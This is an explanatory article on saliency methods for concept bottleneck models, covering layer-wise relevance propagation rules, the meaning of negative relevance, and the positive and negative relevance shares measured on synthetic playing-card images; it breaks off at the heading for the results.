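# Positive and negative relevance shares: measuring whether a model's saliency falls on the right part of the input

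## Saliency maps, concepts and the question of where a model looks

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The saliency method that produces the map gives every pixel a signed number called its relevance, or attribution in many papers. Roughly, relevance is positive where the pixel counted towards the output and negative where it counted against it. Most maps show positive relevance in red and negative in blue.

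The simplest saliency methods take the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, meaning the rate at which the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output's value backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At each step, it divides the value among the neurons of the layer below so that the total stays the same. Whatever the method, the resulting map explains one output of one trained model on one image.

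People use saliency maps to check whether a model reached a right answer from the right evidence. This is hard to judge with an ordinary classifier. If a model names the species of a bird, arguably all the pixels of the bird should matter, and perhaps the water behind it too. It is easier to judge when the model also has to state the colour of the legs, because the evidence for that should be on the legs.

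### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model produces statements of that kind before it predicts a label. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties that people have chosen and named, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The idea is older than deep learning's success with images, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its present form and showed that such models could be nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. The paper's two tasks were identifying birds and grading arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

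The model consists of an encoder *g*, which maps the image *x* to one value per concept, and a predictor *f*, which maps those values to the label, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). For concepts that are either present or absent, the values usually run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as "present". A person can read the concept values and also change them. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that concept to "absent" and use *f* to recompute the grade. This is called an intervention. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than a hundred works on these models and count interventions among their main advantages, along with readable explanations and easier debugging.

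Every training example consists of an image *x*, its concept labels *c* and its label *y*. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

1. Independent training fits *g* to predict the concept labels from images and, separately, fits *f* to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when *f* has to work with the predictions of *g*.
2. Sequential training fits *g* in exactly the same way, then fits *f* to the concept values that *g* predicts.
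3. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer, and as λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as keeping the concepts closest to their human meaning without training *f* to handle *g*'s mistakes, and sequential training as a compromise.

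In joint training, the error on the label also shapes *g*, so the concept values can come to carry information about the label that has nothing to do with the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) showed this by training knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80 on a four-step grading scale, depending on the concept. The joint models, which were supposed to predict the grade from only their own estimate of the same concept, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so the estimate must have contained extra information about the label. The errors of the independent and sequential models were much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept.

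Independent and sequential training use the same encoder *g*, so a saliency map from a concept back to the image is the same for both. Neither method trains *g* on the label.

### A right concept from the wrong pixels

None of the three methods specifies which part of the image the encoder should use. The training data record that an image shows a bone spur, but not which pixels show it. Any pattern in the image that reliably accompanies the label "bone spur" lowers the training error as well as the spur does, and if the same pattern accompanies the label in the test images, the encoder will score well there too. Koh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy when the validation data are skewed.

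They also tested how much the models relied on the background. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one kind of place for each species in training and shuffling the pairing for the test. An ordinary network learned to associate species with scenery and got 63% of the test images wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. The bottleneck models relied less on the background because several species share a concept, so each concept had appeared in front of many kinds of scenery. But their concept error was about 7%, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. The increase is consistent with an encoder that takes some of its evidence from the background, although concepts may simply be harder to recognize in pasted birds.

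Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, illustrate the practical worry with a chest X-ray. A model correctly reports "fracture", and the radiologist naturally assumes that it used the broken bone. But it may have used a splint, or some other feature of the images that hospitals take of injured patients, and the radiologist can't tell which from the concept value. The difference matters later, when a patient has a fracture and no splint, or when the radiologist relies on the model for a second opinion about the bone and the model used something else.

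The problem also affects interventions. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that *f* learns the meaning of a concept value from the values that *g* produces. If the value for "curved beak" follows the species as a whole, *f* will use it as evidence about the species. A person who inspects the beak and corrects the value then gives *f* a number with a different meaning from the one it was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues did not test this consequence directly, but the reasoning seems sound.

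Furby and colleagues define semantically meaningful concept prediction as "the prediction of concepts based on input features that share the same meaning". For "fracture", the model's primary features should be the pixels that show the bone and the break. Furby's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, tightened this to the "minimum set" of such features, so a model that predicts a black bill from the entire bird fails the test, even though the bill is part of the bird. A prediction can meet either definition to a greater or lesser degree. "Primary" allows some relevance to fall elsewhere but doesn't specify how much.

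### Labels for a class and labels for an image

Whether an encoder can learn the right pixels depends partly on its training labels. The most popular dataset in the field, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one crowdworker who was not a bird expert filled in 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The answers were noisy. For example, one worker described a bird's belly as red, while another chose "rufous", a reddish brown, for the same species. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow received that label. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112 concepts.

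The result is class-level annotation, in which all images of a class carry the same concept labels. Instance-level annotation gives each image its own labels, as in the knee X-rays, where two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different concepts. Class-level labels take little work to collect, since CUB needs only 200 sets of them, but they describe the species and can be wrong for the bird in the picture. Koh and colleagues acknowledged exceptions for hidden body parts and for differences of sex and age, but judged the approximation mostly true.

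The mallard shows the effect of an exception. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* that male and female mallards carry the same concept labels in this version of CUB, although they look quite different. Furby later named two of the wrong labels. "White wing" is correct only for the male, and "brown upperparts" only for the female. A training photograph of a male is therefore labelled "brown upperparts: present" even though the image contains none. The encoder can lower its error only by predicting "present" from something else, such as the green head or any other feature that marks the bird as a mallard.

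In the extreme case, an encoder could ignore the concepts altogether. Saralajew and colleagues observe that a model can achieve 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its row of labels, without examining any wing or leg. They also compared the class-level labels with the crowdworkers' original answers and found that the two matched on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, or about 84% when they kept only the answers the workers were sure of.

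On CUB, an encoder that exactly matched the workers' descriptions of each photograph would score about 82% against the class-level labels, whereas the encoders of Koh and colleagues score about 97%. Some of the gap must come from the workers' own mistakes (one worker described the body and tail in a photograph that shows only a head), so a careful encoder might score above 82%. Still, reaching 97% would be difficult without predicting concepts from the species, so very high concept accuracy on this dataset is, if anything, a reason to suspect that the encoder is doing this.

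### The bird maps of 2021

Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps from individual concepts back to the image, using joint and independent bottleneck models trained on CUB. Their main method was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank or noisy image to the real one. For "wing pattern" they averaged the maps for the values solid, spotted and striped, and the relevance covered the whole bird. For "leg colour" they tried three saliency methods, and none highlighted the leg. The maps in their appendix, which include "bill shape", come from training images on which both models had predicted the concepts correctly, so the misplaced relevance did not come from failed predictions.

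They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. But they also suspected that existing saliency methods may be "ill-equipped to study attribution for concept bottlenecks". Perhaps the encoder used the wing and the map failed to show it.

This spread had at least three possible causes: the training method, the saliency method and the labels. The training method is probably not the full explanation, because the independent model, whose encoder never received a signal from the species label, spread its relevance over the bird just as the joint model did. In 2023, Furby and colleagues tried a different saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and again found relevance all over the bird, with the eyes often standing out. Concepts with nearly equal predicted values also had nearly identical maps, such as "brown crown" (0.997) and "pointed wings"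 (0.998) for a Bewick's wren. This agreement makes the saliency method a less likely cause, although two methods can share a fault. Furby and colleagues leaned towards the class-level labels as the cause and proposed trying instance-level ones. Comparisons on CUB alone could not settle the question, because every model in them had learned from the same faulty labels.

More pictures could not settle the question either. CUB has 112 concepts and 11,788 photographs, so a single model has some 1.3 million possible maps. A paper can print only a few dozen, and a reader cannot tell whether those are typical. Borderline cases are also hard to judge by eye. Wings take up a good part of a bird, so a map that covers the bird evenly will put a fair amount of red on the wing, and someone who hopes to see the wing highlighted may well see it that way. Showing that one model does better than another, or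 better than an even spread, requires a number averaged over many images.

In the same 2023 paper, Furby and colleagues made a first attempt at one. CUB marks each body part with only a point, so they measured the distance from the most relevant pixel to the point for the right part. In images 299 pixels wide, this distance averaged around 100 pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation and about a third more with integrated gradients. This confirmed what the pictures had suggested, but the measure uses only the strongest pixel in each map and leaves out negative relevance entirely. Using the rest of the map requires images in which someone has outlined where each concept appears. In 2024 Furby and colleagues used such images to measure what share of the positive relevance, and what share of the negative, fell inside the outline.

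## What positive and negative relevance mean

Measuring the two shares separately only makes sense if positive and negative relevance mean different things, and what they mean depends on the saliency method. Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain their playing-card models and mainly Guided Grad-CAM to explain their chest X-ray models. A negative value means something quite different in each method.

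### How LRP divides up an output

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. The main constraint, conservation, requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the model's output. The paper gives an example of a division that satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the output, so that every pixel of a recognised cat would count in favour of "cat". LRP's usefulness therefore depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

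The usual rules are based on what each neuron contributed when the model made its prediction. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and feeds neuron k in the next layer through a connection with weight wⱼₖ, it contributes zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to k. Neuron k adds up the contributions it receives to get zₖ, and usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Working backward from the concept's output, LRP divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it adds up the relevance it receives from each of them.

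The basic rule, LRP-0, is a direct translation of this:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

For any one neuron k, the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. Many neurons also add a constant, the bias, which absorbs some relevance. When a contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total, its fraction is negative and the relevance changes sign as it passes down.

A network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let a = b = c = 1, and let

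h1 = ReLU(2a + b) = 3
h2 = ReLU(b + c) = 2
output = h1 − h2 = 1

We have one unit of relevance to distribute. The neuron h1 contributed 3 to the total of 1, so it receives 3, and h2 contributed −2, so it receives −2. Two thirds of h1's relevance goes to a and one third to b, which gives them 2 and 1. The −2 at h2 splits evenly between b and c, which receive −1 each. The totals are a = 2, b = 1 − 1 = 0 and c = −1, which sum to 1, the amount we started with.

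In this network, an input's relevance equals the amount the output would fall if that input were set to zero. Setting a to zero would lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. Setting b to zero would leave it unchanged, and setting c to zero would raise it by 1. The match is exact only because both ReLUs stay active throughout. In a large network, removing an input switches some neurons on and others off, so relevance is at best a rough guide to what removal would do.

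The network uses b in both of its hidden neurons, but the two effects cancel, so b gets a zero. On a saliency map, such a pixel looks the same as one that the network ignored.

The signs also depend on the value LRP-0 starts from. A concept encoder computes a raw score, which is above zero for "present" and below zero for "absent", and then maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If LRP-0 starts from the raw score, positive relevance always marks what raised the score, even when the concept came out as absent. If it starts from a mapped value of, say, 0.2, the first step divides a positive number by a negative total, and every sign in the map flips. Bach and colleagues avoid this by subtracting 0.5 from outputs that are probabilities.

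### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

LRP-0 has a practical fault. When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, zₖ is close to zero and the fractions become enormous. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

This leaves the signs unchanged but loses some relevance, especially at neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. With ε = 1 in the top layer of the worked network, h1 would receive 1.5 and h2 −1, so half of the original unit of relevance would be lost. Researchers often choose a much smaller ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, used 0.001.

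The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of *EVO-LRP* (2025) it amounts to

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · z⁺ⱼₖ / z⁺ₖ − β · z⁻ⱼₖ / z⁻ₖ) · Rₖ

Here z⁺ⱼₖ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, z⁻ⱼₖ is the same for negative contributions, and z⁺ₖ and z⁻ₖ are their sums. The two settings must satisfy α − β = 1 with β at least zero. (Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign in the middle and required α + β = 1, which is the same rule with the sign of β reversed.)

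Under this rule, the person drawing the map decides how much negative relevance it shows. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron that has contributions of both signs passes on positive and negative relevance in the ratio 2 to 1, regardless of how strong the evidence was on either side. In the worked network, h1 would receive 2 and h2 would receive −1. If h2 had contributed only −0.1, the ratio would still be 2 to 1, whereas LRP-0 would make it 30 to 1. Bach and colleagues present this as a useful manual control, and it may well be useful for making a readable picture. But the overall amount of blue in an alpha-beta map is a poor measure of how much evidence the model found against a concept.

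Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative contributions. In the worked network, h1 then receives the whole unit of relevance because it is the only positive contributor, and h2 receives nothing. The unit at h1 splits into 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b, and c gets 0 even though it lowered the output. Yet b has no effect on the output, which is 2a − c as long as no input is negative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of saliency methods, notes that under some LRP rules an input can receive relevance even when the output does not depend on it.

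The α = 1, β = 0 setting is still popular because it works well in deep networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on one early image network, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one.

### Where the sign comes from

With α = 1 and β = 0, every fraction in the formula lies between 0 and 1, so a neuron can pass on only relevance of the same sign as its own. If every layer uses this rule, all the relevance in the map has the sign of the starting value. A positive output therefore produces an entirely red map, with no negative relevance to measure.

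If only the lower layers use the rule, they pass on whatever signs the upper layers have produced. In the worked network, with α = 1, β = 0 below the output, LRP-0 at the output gives 3 to h1 and −2 to h2. The lower layer splits these amounts as before, and the result is again a = 2, b = 0, c = −1.

The combination differs from pure LRP-0 when a lower neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of −2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1. LRP-0 gives them −3 and +1. The second input gets positive relevance because it reduced the activation of a neuron that counted against the concept. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs get −2 and 0, so this indirect support disappears. Blue on such a map therefore marks pixels that helped to activate a neuron the upper layers counted against the concept, rather than every pixel that lowered the output.

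Furby and colleagues' playing-card encoder is a standard image network with eight convolutional layers, in which each neuron is connected to a small patch of the layer below, followed by three fully connected layers. Starting from the pixels, they used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the first four convolutional layers, the epsilon rule in the next four and LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers. For their deeper bird model of 2023, they used the same rules in the same order, over seven, six and three layers. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a different combination, recommended elsewhere as best practice, that uses the alpha-beta rule in all the convolutional layers. With α = 1 and β = 0 in that combination, only the fully connected layers determine whether relevance is positive or negative.

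Furby shows in his thesis why the mixture is necessary. He took a photograph of people in canoes with a bridge behind them and made one relevance map for the output "canoe" and another for "suspension bridge". With α = 1, β = 0 in every layer, the two maps were the same. With the composite, the map for "suspension bridge" had positive relevance on the bridge and negative relevance on the people in the canoes, and the map for "canoe" had the reverse.

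Gu, Yang and Tresp had run into this before in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They explained the predictions of three well-known image networks, using α = 1, β = 0 in every layer but the first. For each photograph, they drew one map for each of the three most likely classes and one for ten classes picked at random from the hundred most likely. The four maps were almost identical. They attributed this to the network's pattern of active neurons, which depends on the image but not on the output being explained.

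In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reject that diagnosis and offer a mathematical one. With α = 1 and β = 0, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. By the time relevance reaches the pixels, the choice of output can only scale the map or flip its sign. On a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the maps for the two animals were practically indistinguishable.

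Sixt and colleagues' explanation seems better, because LRP-0 uses the same active neurons, yet its maps did change with the output in their experiments. This result also corrects Furby's thesis, which attributes the problem to using any single rule throughout. A single rule is harmful if it discards the negative contributions. Furby's other complaint, that uniform rules can give noisy maps, does apply to LRP-0.

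The composite solves only part of the problem. Sixt and colleagues tested a version that uses the alpha-beta rule in all the convolutional layers, and found that the upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but could not change which details the lower layers picked out. The composite for the playing cards keeps the epsilon rule in half of its convolutional layers, which probably allows finer control, but it is still safer to read its signs as applying to patches of the image than to single pixels.

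### Signs in other saliency methods

Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output at that pixel. Sixt and colleagues note that this gives the same result as LRP-0 in a network with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. In the worked network, the gradients are 2, 0 and −1 and the inputs are all 1, so the relevances are also 2, 0 and −1.

The multiplication makes the sign depend on how the pixels are coded. A pixel with the value 0 gets no relevance, and a pixel with a negative value gets relevance of the opposite sign to its gradient. Bach and colleagues used this in their experiments on handwritten digits by rescaling the images so that ink was 1 and blank paper was −1, which allowed blank areas to count as evidence too.

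The same property may explain half of a puzzling result from the 2023 bird models. When Furby and colleagues used LRP-0 to trace the species label back to the concepts, two of the four models often gave positive relevance to concepts they had predicted as absent and negative relevance to concepts they had predicted as present. Those two models passed raw scores to the label predictor without mapping them to the range from 0 to 1. An absent concept then has a negative value, which gives a positive product when multiplied by a negative weight. So the absence of a red wing can reasonably count in favour of a crow. This does not explain why the present concepts had negative weights, which Furby and colleagues leave as an open question.

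Integrated gradients replaces the pixel's value with its difference from a baseline, a reference image that the user chooses:

relevance = (pixel value − baseline value) × average gradient on the straight path from baseline to image

The relevances add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, note that the baseline for images is typically all black. With a black baseline, negative relevance means that changing a pixel from black to its actual value lowered the output. A pixel that is already black gets zero relevance, however much the model depends on it. This is awkward for a concept such as "Four of Clubs", whose symbols are black.

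A different baseline can reverse the signs even if the network and its input stay the same. If the baseline in the worked network is 2 for every input instead of 0, then a gets −2 and c gets +1, because both inputs are now below the baseline.

| Method on the worked network | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, and Input×Gradient | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 in every layer | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
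| LRP-0 above, α = 1, β = 0 below | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Grad-CAM takes gradients only as far back as the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse maps that each record where one learned pattern appears in the image. The method averages the gradient over each map to get a single weight, adds up the maps with those weights, applies a ReLU to the sum and enlarges the result to image size. The weighted sum can be negative where the image has patterns that lower the output. The ReLU sets those negative values to zero, so a standard Grad-CAM map shows a region that counted against the concept the same way as an irrelevant one.

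Guided Grad-CAM does have negative values, but they come from a second method, guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the fine-grained map from guided backpropagation, which passes the gradient back through the network and sets it to zero at every ReLU where it is negative. In the last row of the table, h2 has a negative gradient, so everything that came through h2 is lost. Deconvolution, a related method, has the same limitation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that deconvolution cannot show evidence against reading a digit as a 9.

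Negative values can reappear after the last of these ReLUs, in the step from the first layer of neurons to the pixels. Many first-layer neurons respond to an edge, with a positive weight on the bright side and a negative weight on the dark side. If such a neuron supports the output, guided backpropagation gives positive values to the pixels on the bright side of the edge and negative values to those on the dark side. The Grad-CAM map is never negative, so multiplying by it doesn't flip these signs. A negative value in Guided Grad-CAM therefore roughly means that a darker pixel there would have supported the output more strongly. It does not mark evidence against the concept, and in a chest X-ray the red and the blue may be two sides of the same rib.

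### Three readings of negative relevance

In LRP and Input×Gradient, negative relevance is related to what lowered the output, but people can still disagree about what it shows. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) observes that its meaning may vary between methods and that few people have analysed its influence. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) is designed to assign negative values to the parts of an image that are unrelated to the prediction, such as the background behind an animal. Apart from such special cases, negative relevance can be read in at least three ways.

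Bach and colleagues intended negative relevance as evidence against what the output stands for. They tested this by computing maps for the wrong digit and inverting the pixels with the most negative relevance, from ink to paper or from paper to ink. When they did this to images of a 3 using the map for "8", the network began to classify them as 8s. With images of a 4 and the map for "9", the output for "9" rose only moderately, because the changes left a blob on a stick rather than a clean 9. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) ran a similar test on photographs with a different saliency method, and found that the classifier's confidence rose as its negative evidence was removed. These results support the basic claim that the pixels were lowering the output, but they don't explain why.

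One possible reason for negative relevance is that the pixels are evidence for a rival class. The people in the canoes count against "suspension bridge" presumably because they count towards "canoe", and the network learned to treat these labels as alternatives. Likewise, the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 counts strongly towards "4" and against "9". Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for their identical maps, builds in this reading. It computes one map for the class and another for its opposite, such as "zebra" and "non-zebra", and subtracts the second from the first. A negative difference means the pixel matters more to the opposite, although the published method then sets those values to zero.

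An ordinary classifier chooses one label out of many, so every label competes with all the others. A concept encoder makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each concept, so several can be right at once and only some concepts are rivals. For example, "brown crown" is a natural rival of "black crown" but not of "pointed wings". When a concept has a plausible rival, one can draw the rival's map and check whether the pixels that are negative for the concept are positive for the rival.

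Negative relevance can also reflect a correction for something else in the image. Suppose the model relies on a feature that responds to both the concept and a nuisance, such as the photograph's overall brightness. The model can do better by measuring the nuisance elsewhere in the image and subtracting it. The pixels where it measures the nuisance then get negative relevance, although they contain no evidence for or against the concept. Sixt and colleagues mention the underlying problem when they describe a layer's inputs as a mixture of signal and noise, and they cite earlier work showing that LRP can explain even linear models incorrectly when the input is noisy.

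Removing the negative pixels would raise the output under all three readings, so the tests described above can't distinguish them. One could test for a correction by removing the nuisance from the whole image at once. If the negative pixels are a correction, the feature and the correction would shrink together, and the output would hardly change.

The playing card images show how hard it can be to tell whether negative relevance marks evidence against a concept or a correction. Each image shows three cards, and for a concept such as "Jack of Spades" Furby and colleagues found negative relevance spread over the other two. Those cards could be evidence against the jack. If the cards are drawn at random from a full pack, the chance that an image contains a given card is 3 in 52, but it drops to 2 in 51 once one other card is known and to 1 in 50 after a second. The other cards are not strictly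 rivals, since they appear alongside the jack and the model is supposed to report all three. But they could easily prompt a correction. A feature that responds to spade symbols will also respond to a Three of Spades, and the model may have to subtract that contribution. If the model is correcting for shared symbols, it should put more negative relevance on another spade than on a diamond, whereas if it is only using the change in probability, it should put negative relevance on the other two cards whatever their suit.

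## The positive and negative share, defined and tested on playing cards

The positive share is the fraction of a map's positive relevance that falls on the concept the map explains, and the negative share is the same fraction for negative relevance. Furby and colleagues used the pair in 2024 to check their playing-card encoders. They described the calculation in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Take the map for one concept in one image, let Rₚ be the relevance of pixel p, and separate the two signs:

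R⁺ₚ = max(Rₚ, 0)
R⁻ₚ = max(−Rₚ, 0)

Both are zero or more, so a pixel with a relevance of −3 has R⁺ = 0 and R⁻ = 3. Then

positive share = (sum of R⁺ₚ over the concept's region) / (sum of R⁺ₚ over all concept regions in the image)

negative share = (sum of R⁻ₚ over the concept's region) / (sum of R⁻ₚ over all concept regions in the image)

For the playing cards, a concept is a card such as "Four of Clubs", and its region is the part of the image that the card covers. The denominator includes all three cards in the image and excludes the background. Each card has its own map, so one image gives three pairs of shares.

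Suppose an image shows cards A, B and C, and we draw the map for A. Card A receives +6 and −1, while B and C each receive +1 and −2. The positive relevance adds up to 8, of which A has 6, so the positive share is 75%. The negative relevance adds up to 5, of which A has 1, so the negative share is 20%. If the encoder had spread its relevance evenly over the three cards, both shares would be 33%.

Positive and negative relevance should be separated before dividing. The net relevance of the three cards is 5, −1 and −1, for a total of 3, so A's share of the net relevance would be 5/3, or 167%. If B and C had negative relevance of −3.5 each instead of −2, the net total would be zero and the share would be undefined.

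The shares don't depend on the total amount of positive or negative relevance. If every negative value in the example were ten times larger, the negative share would still be 20%. The same negative share can therefore come from strong evidence against a concept or from a faint blue tint, and only the map shows which.

Both shares are undefined for a concept that is absent from the image, because it has no region. Entering zero instead would make every absent card look like one the encoder had overlooked. An encoder for a full pack makes 52 predictions per image, but the shares can be used to check only the three for cards that are present. They cannot be used to check how the encoder rules out the other 49, or to help explain why it reports a card that is not in the image. A share is also undefined when the map has no relevance of that sign on any card. For example, the negative share is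 undefined for an entirely red map.

### Reading the two shares together

Each share can be high or low, which makes four combinations. The table gives an example of each for the map of card A, with an even spread in the last row.

| Card A | B and C, each | Positive share of A | Negative share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6, −1 | +1, −2 | 75% | 20% |
| +6, −8 | +1, −1 | 75% | 80% |
| +2, −1 | +4, −2 | 20% | 20% |
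| +2, −8 | +4, −1 | 20% | 80% |
| +2, −2 | +2, −2 | 33% | 33% |

Furby and colleagues take a high positive share and a low negative share to mean that the model has learned a semantically meaningful mapping. Most of the evidence for card A then comes from card A itself, and most of the evidence against it comes from elsewhere. They set no cut-off for "high" or "low", but Furby treats the even spread as the baseline that a model has to beat.

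When both shares are high, the encoder relies mainly on the right card, but much of the evidence there counts against the concept. Part of the card may look like a different card, as the symbols on a Four of Clubs look like those on a five. The saliency method may also be responsible, since Guided Grad-CAM tends to put red and blue on opposite sides of the same edge.

When both shares are low, most of the saliency is on the other cards. The encoder may be predicting A from the cards that usually appear with it.

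A low positive share with a high negative share would mean that card A counts against its own concept while its neighbours count in favour of it. A sign error in the value the saliency method starts from can produce the same pattern, because it flips the map and turns a positive share of 75% and a negative share of 20% into 20% and 75%. That sign is therefore worth checking before drawing conclusions about what the encoder has learned.

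Both shares are needed because the positive share does not distinguish the first row of the table from the second, and the negative share does not distinguish the first from the third.

Still, the requirement for a low negative share does not fit well with the definition it is supposed to test. Suppose an encoder recognises the Four of Clubs from that card alone. All its relevance falls on the card, so its positive share is 100%. If the map contains any negative relevance, its negative share is 100% too. This encoder meets the definition of semantically meaningful prediction, but it lands in the second row. To get a low negative share, an encoder has to put negative relevance on the other cards, so its prediction depends on them. Under the stricter definition in Furby's thesis, which allows only the minimum set of features, that dependence is a fault unless the encoder needs those cards.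 The positive share is therefore the more direct test, and the negative share is mainly useful for detecting when a card's own features count against predicting it.

### Averaging over many images

Each pair of shares describes one map, so describing an encoder requires combining many maps. One can either calculate the share in each image and take the mean, or add up the relevance over all the images before dividing. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces the names for these methods to the statistician Yule, who in 1934 called the first an "average of ratios" and the second a "ratio of averages".

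Averaging the images' shares and adding up their relevance before dividing can give quite different answers. Say the right card receives 6 of 8 units of positive relevance in one image (75%) and 10 of 40 in another (25%). The average of the two shares is 50%. Adding first gives 16 out of 48, or 33%, the same as an even spread would give. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) makes the general point that an overall ratio is not the average of the separate ratios unless one weights them. Here the weights would be 8 and 40, the amounts of positive relevance in the two images.

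With LRP, summing relevance across images before computing the shares tends to give more weight to images in which the encoder was confident, because their maps contain more total relevance. Averaging the shares of individual images weights every image equally, which seems fairer but makes the average negative share less reliable. In an image with almost no negative relevance, a few faint pixels may put the negative share at 0% or 100%, and that share counts as much as one from an image with a lot of negative relevance.

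Furby and colleagues report "averaged proportions" from their five training runs, and Furby says that he "averaged the individual results across testing dataset samples". This probably means that they calculated a share for each image, then averaged the shares over the images and the five models, but neither work gives a formula to confirm this.

### The playing-card images

Furby and colleagues generated their own images to get the outlines and accurate labels that the bird photographs lacked. Their program places cards from an ornate English pack in a line on a photograph of a texture, and varies the background and the cards' size, angle and position. The program also records the coordinates of each card's four corners, according to the dataset's page, *Playing cards*. The concept regions are therefore exact, and a card labelled as present is always visible.

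Each region covers the whole card, including the blank areas between the symbols, so the shares measure whether the relevance falls on the right card, but not whether it falls on the right part of that card.

Each variant of the dataset has 10,000 images, with 7,000 for training and 3,000 for validation. In the two main variants, every image shows three cards and the concepts are the 52 cards of a full pack. The label is the hand that the three cards make in Three Card Poker: a straight flush, three of a kind, a straight, a flush, a pair or a high card. (A third variant has class-level labels and uses only 11 cards.)

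The random cards variant draws three different cards at random, so each card gives no useful information about the others, apart from the slight effect of drawing without replacement. There are 22,100 possible combinations and only 7,000 training images, so most validation images show a combination absent from the encoder's training images. The drawback is that the hand types are very unevenly represented, with 5,191 training images showing a high card and only 20 showing a straight flush.

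The Poker cards dataset has about 1,166 training images for each of the six hands. Only 48 combinations make a straight flush, so the program repeats each of them about 24 times in the training images, which creates correlations between cards. If the program chooses evenly among the possible combinations for each hand, the Queen of Spades appears in about 17% of the images that contain the Jack of Spades, compared with about 4% in random cards.

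The encoders are the VGG-11 networks described in the previous section. During training, Furby and colleagues flipped images at random, altered their colours and turned some of them grey. The colour changes make red and black a less reliable guide to suit, and presumably push the encoder towards the shapes of the symbols. The finished maps showed the most positive relevance on the symbols.

The average concept accuracy was very good, at 99.93% for random cards and 99.91% for poker cards. The random-card encoders made about one mistake in every 28 images, with 52 predictions per image. The percentages look a little better than they are, because an encoder that answered "absent" for every card would be right 49 times out of 52 and score 94%.

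### The results for random and poker cards

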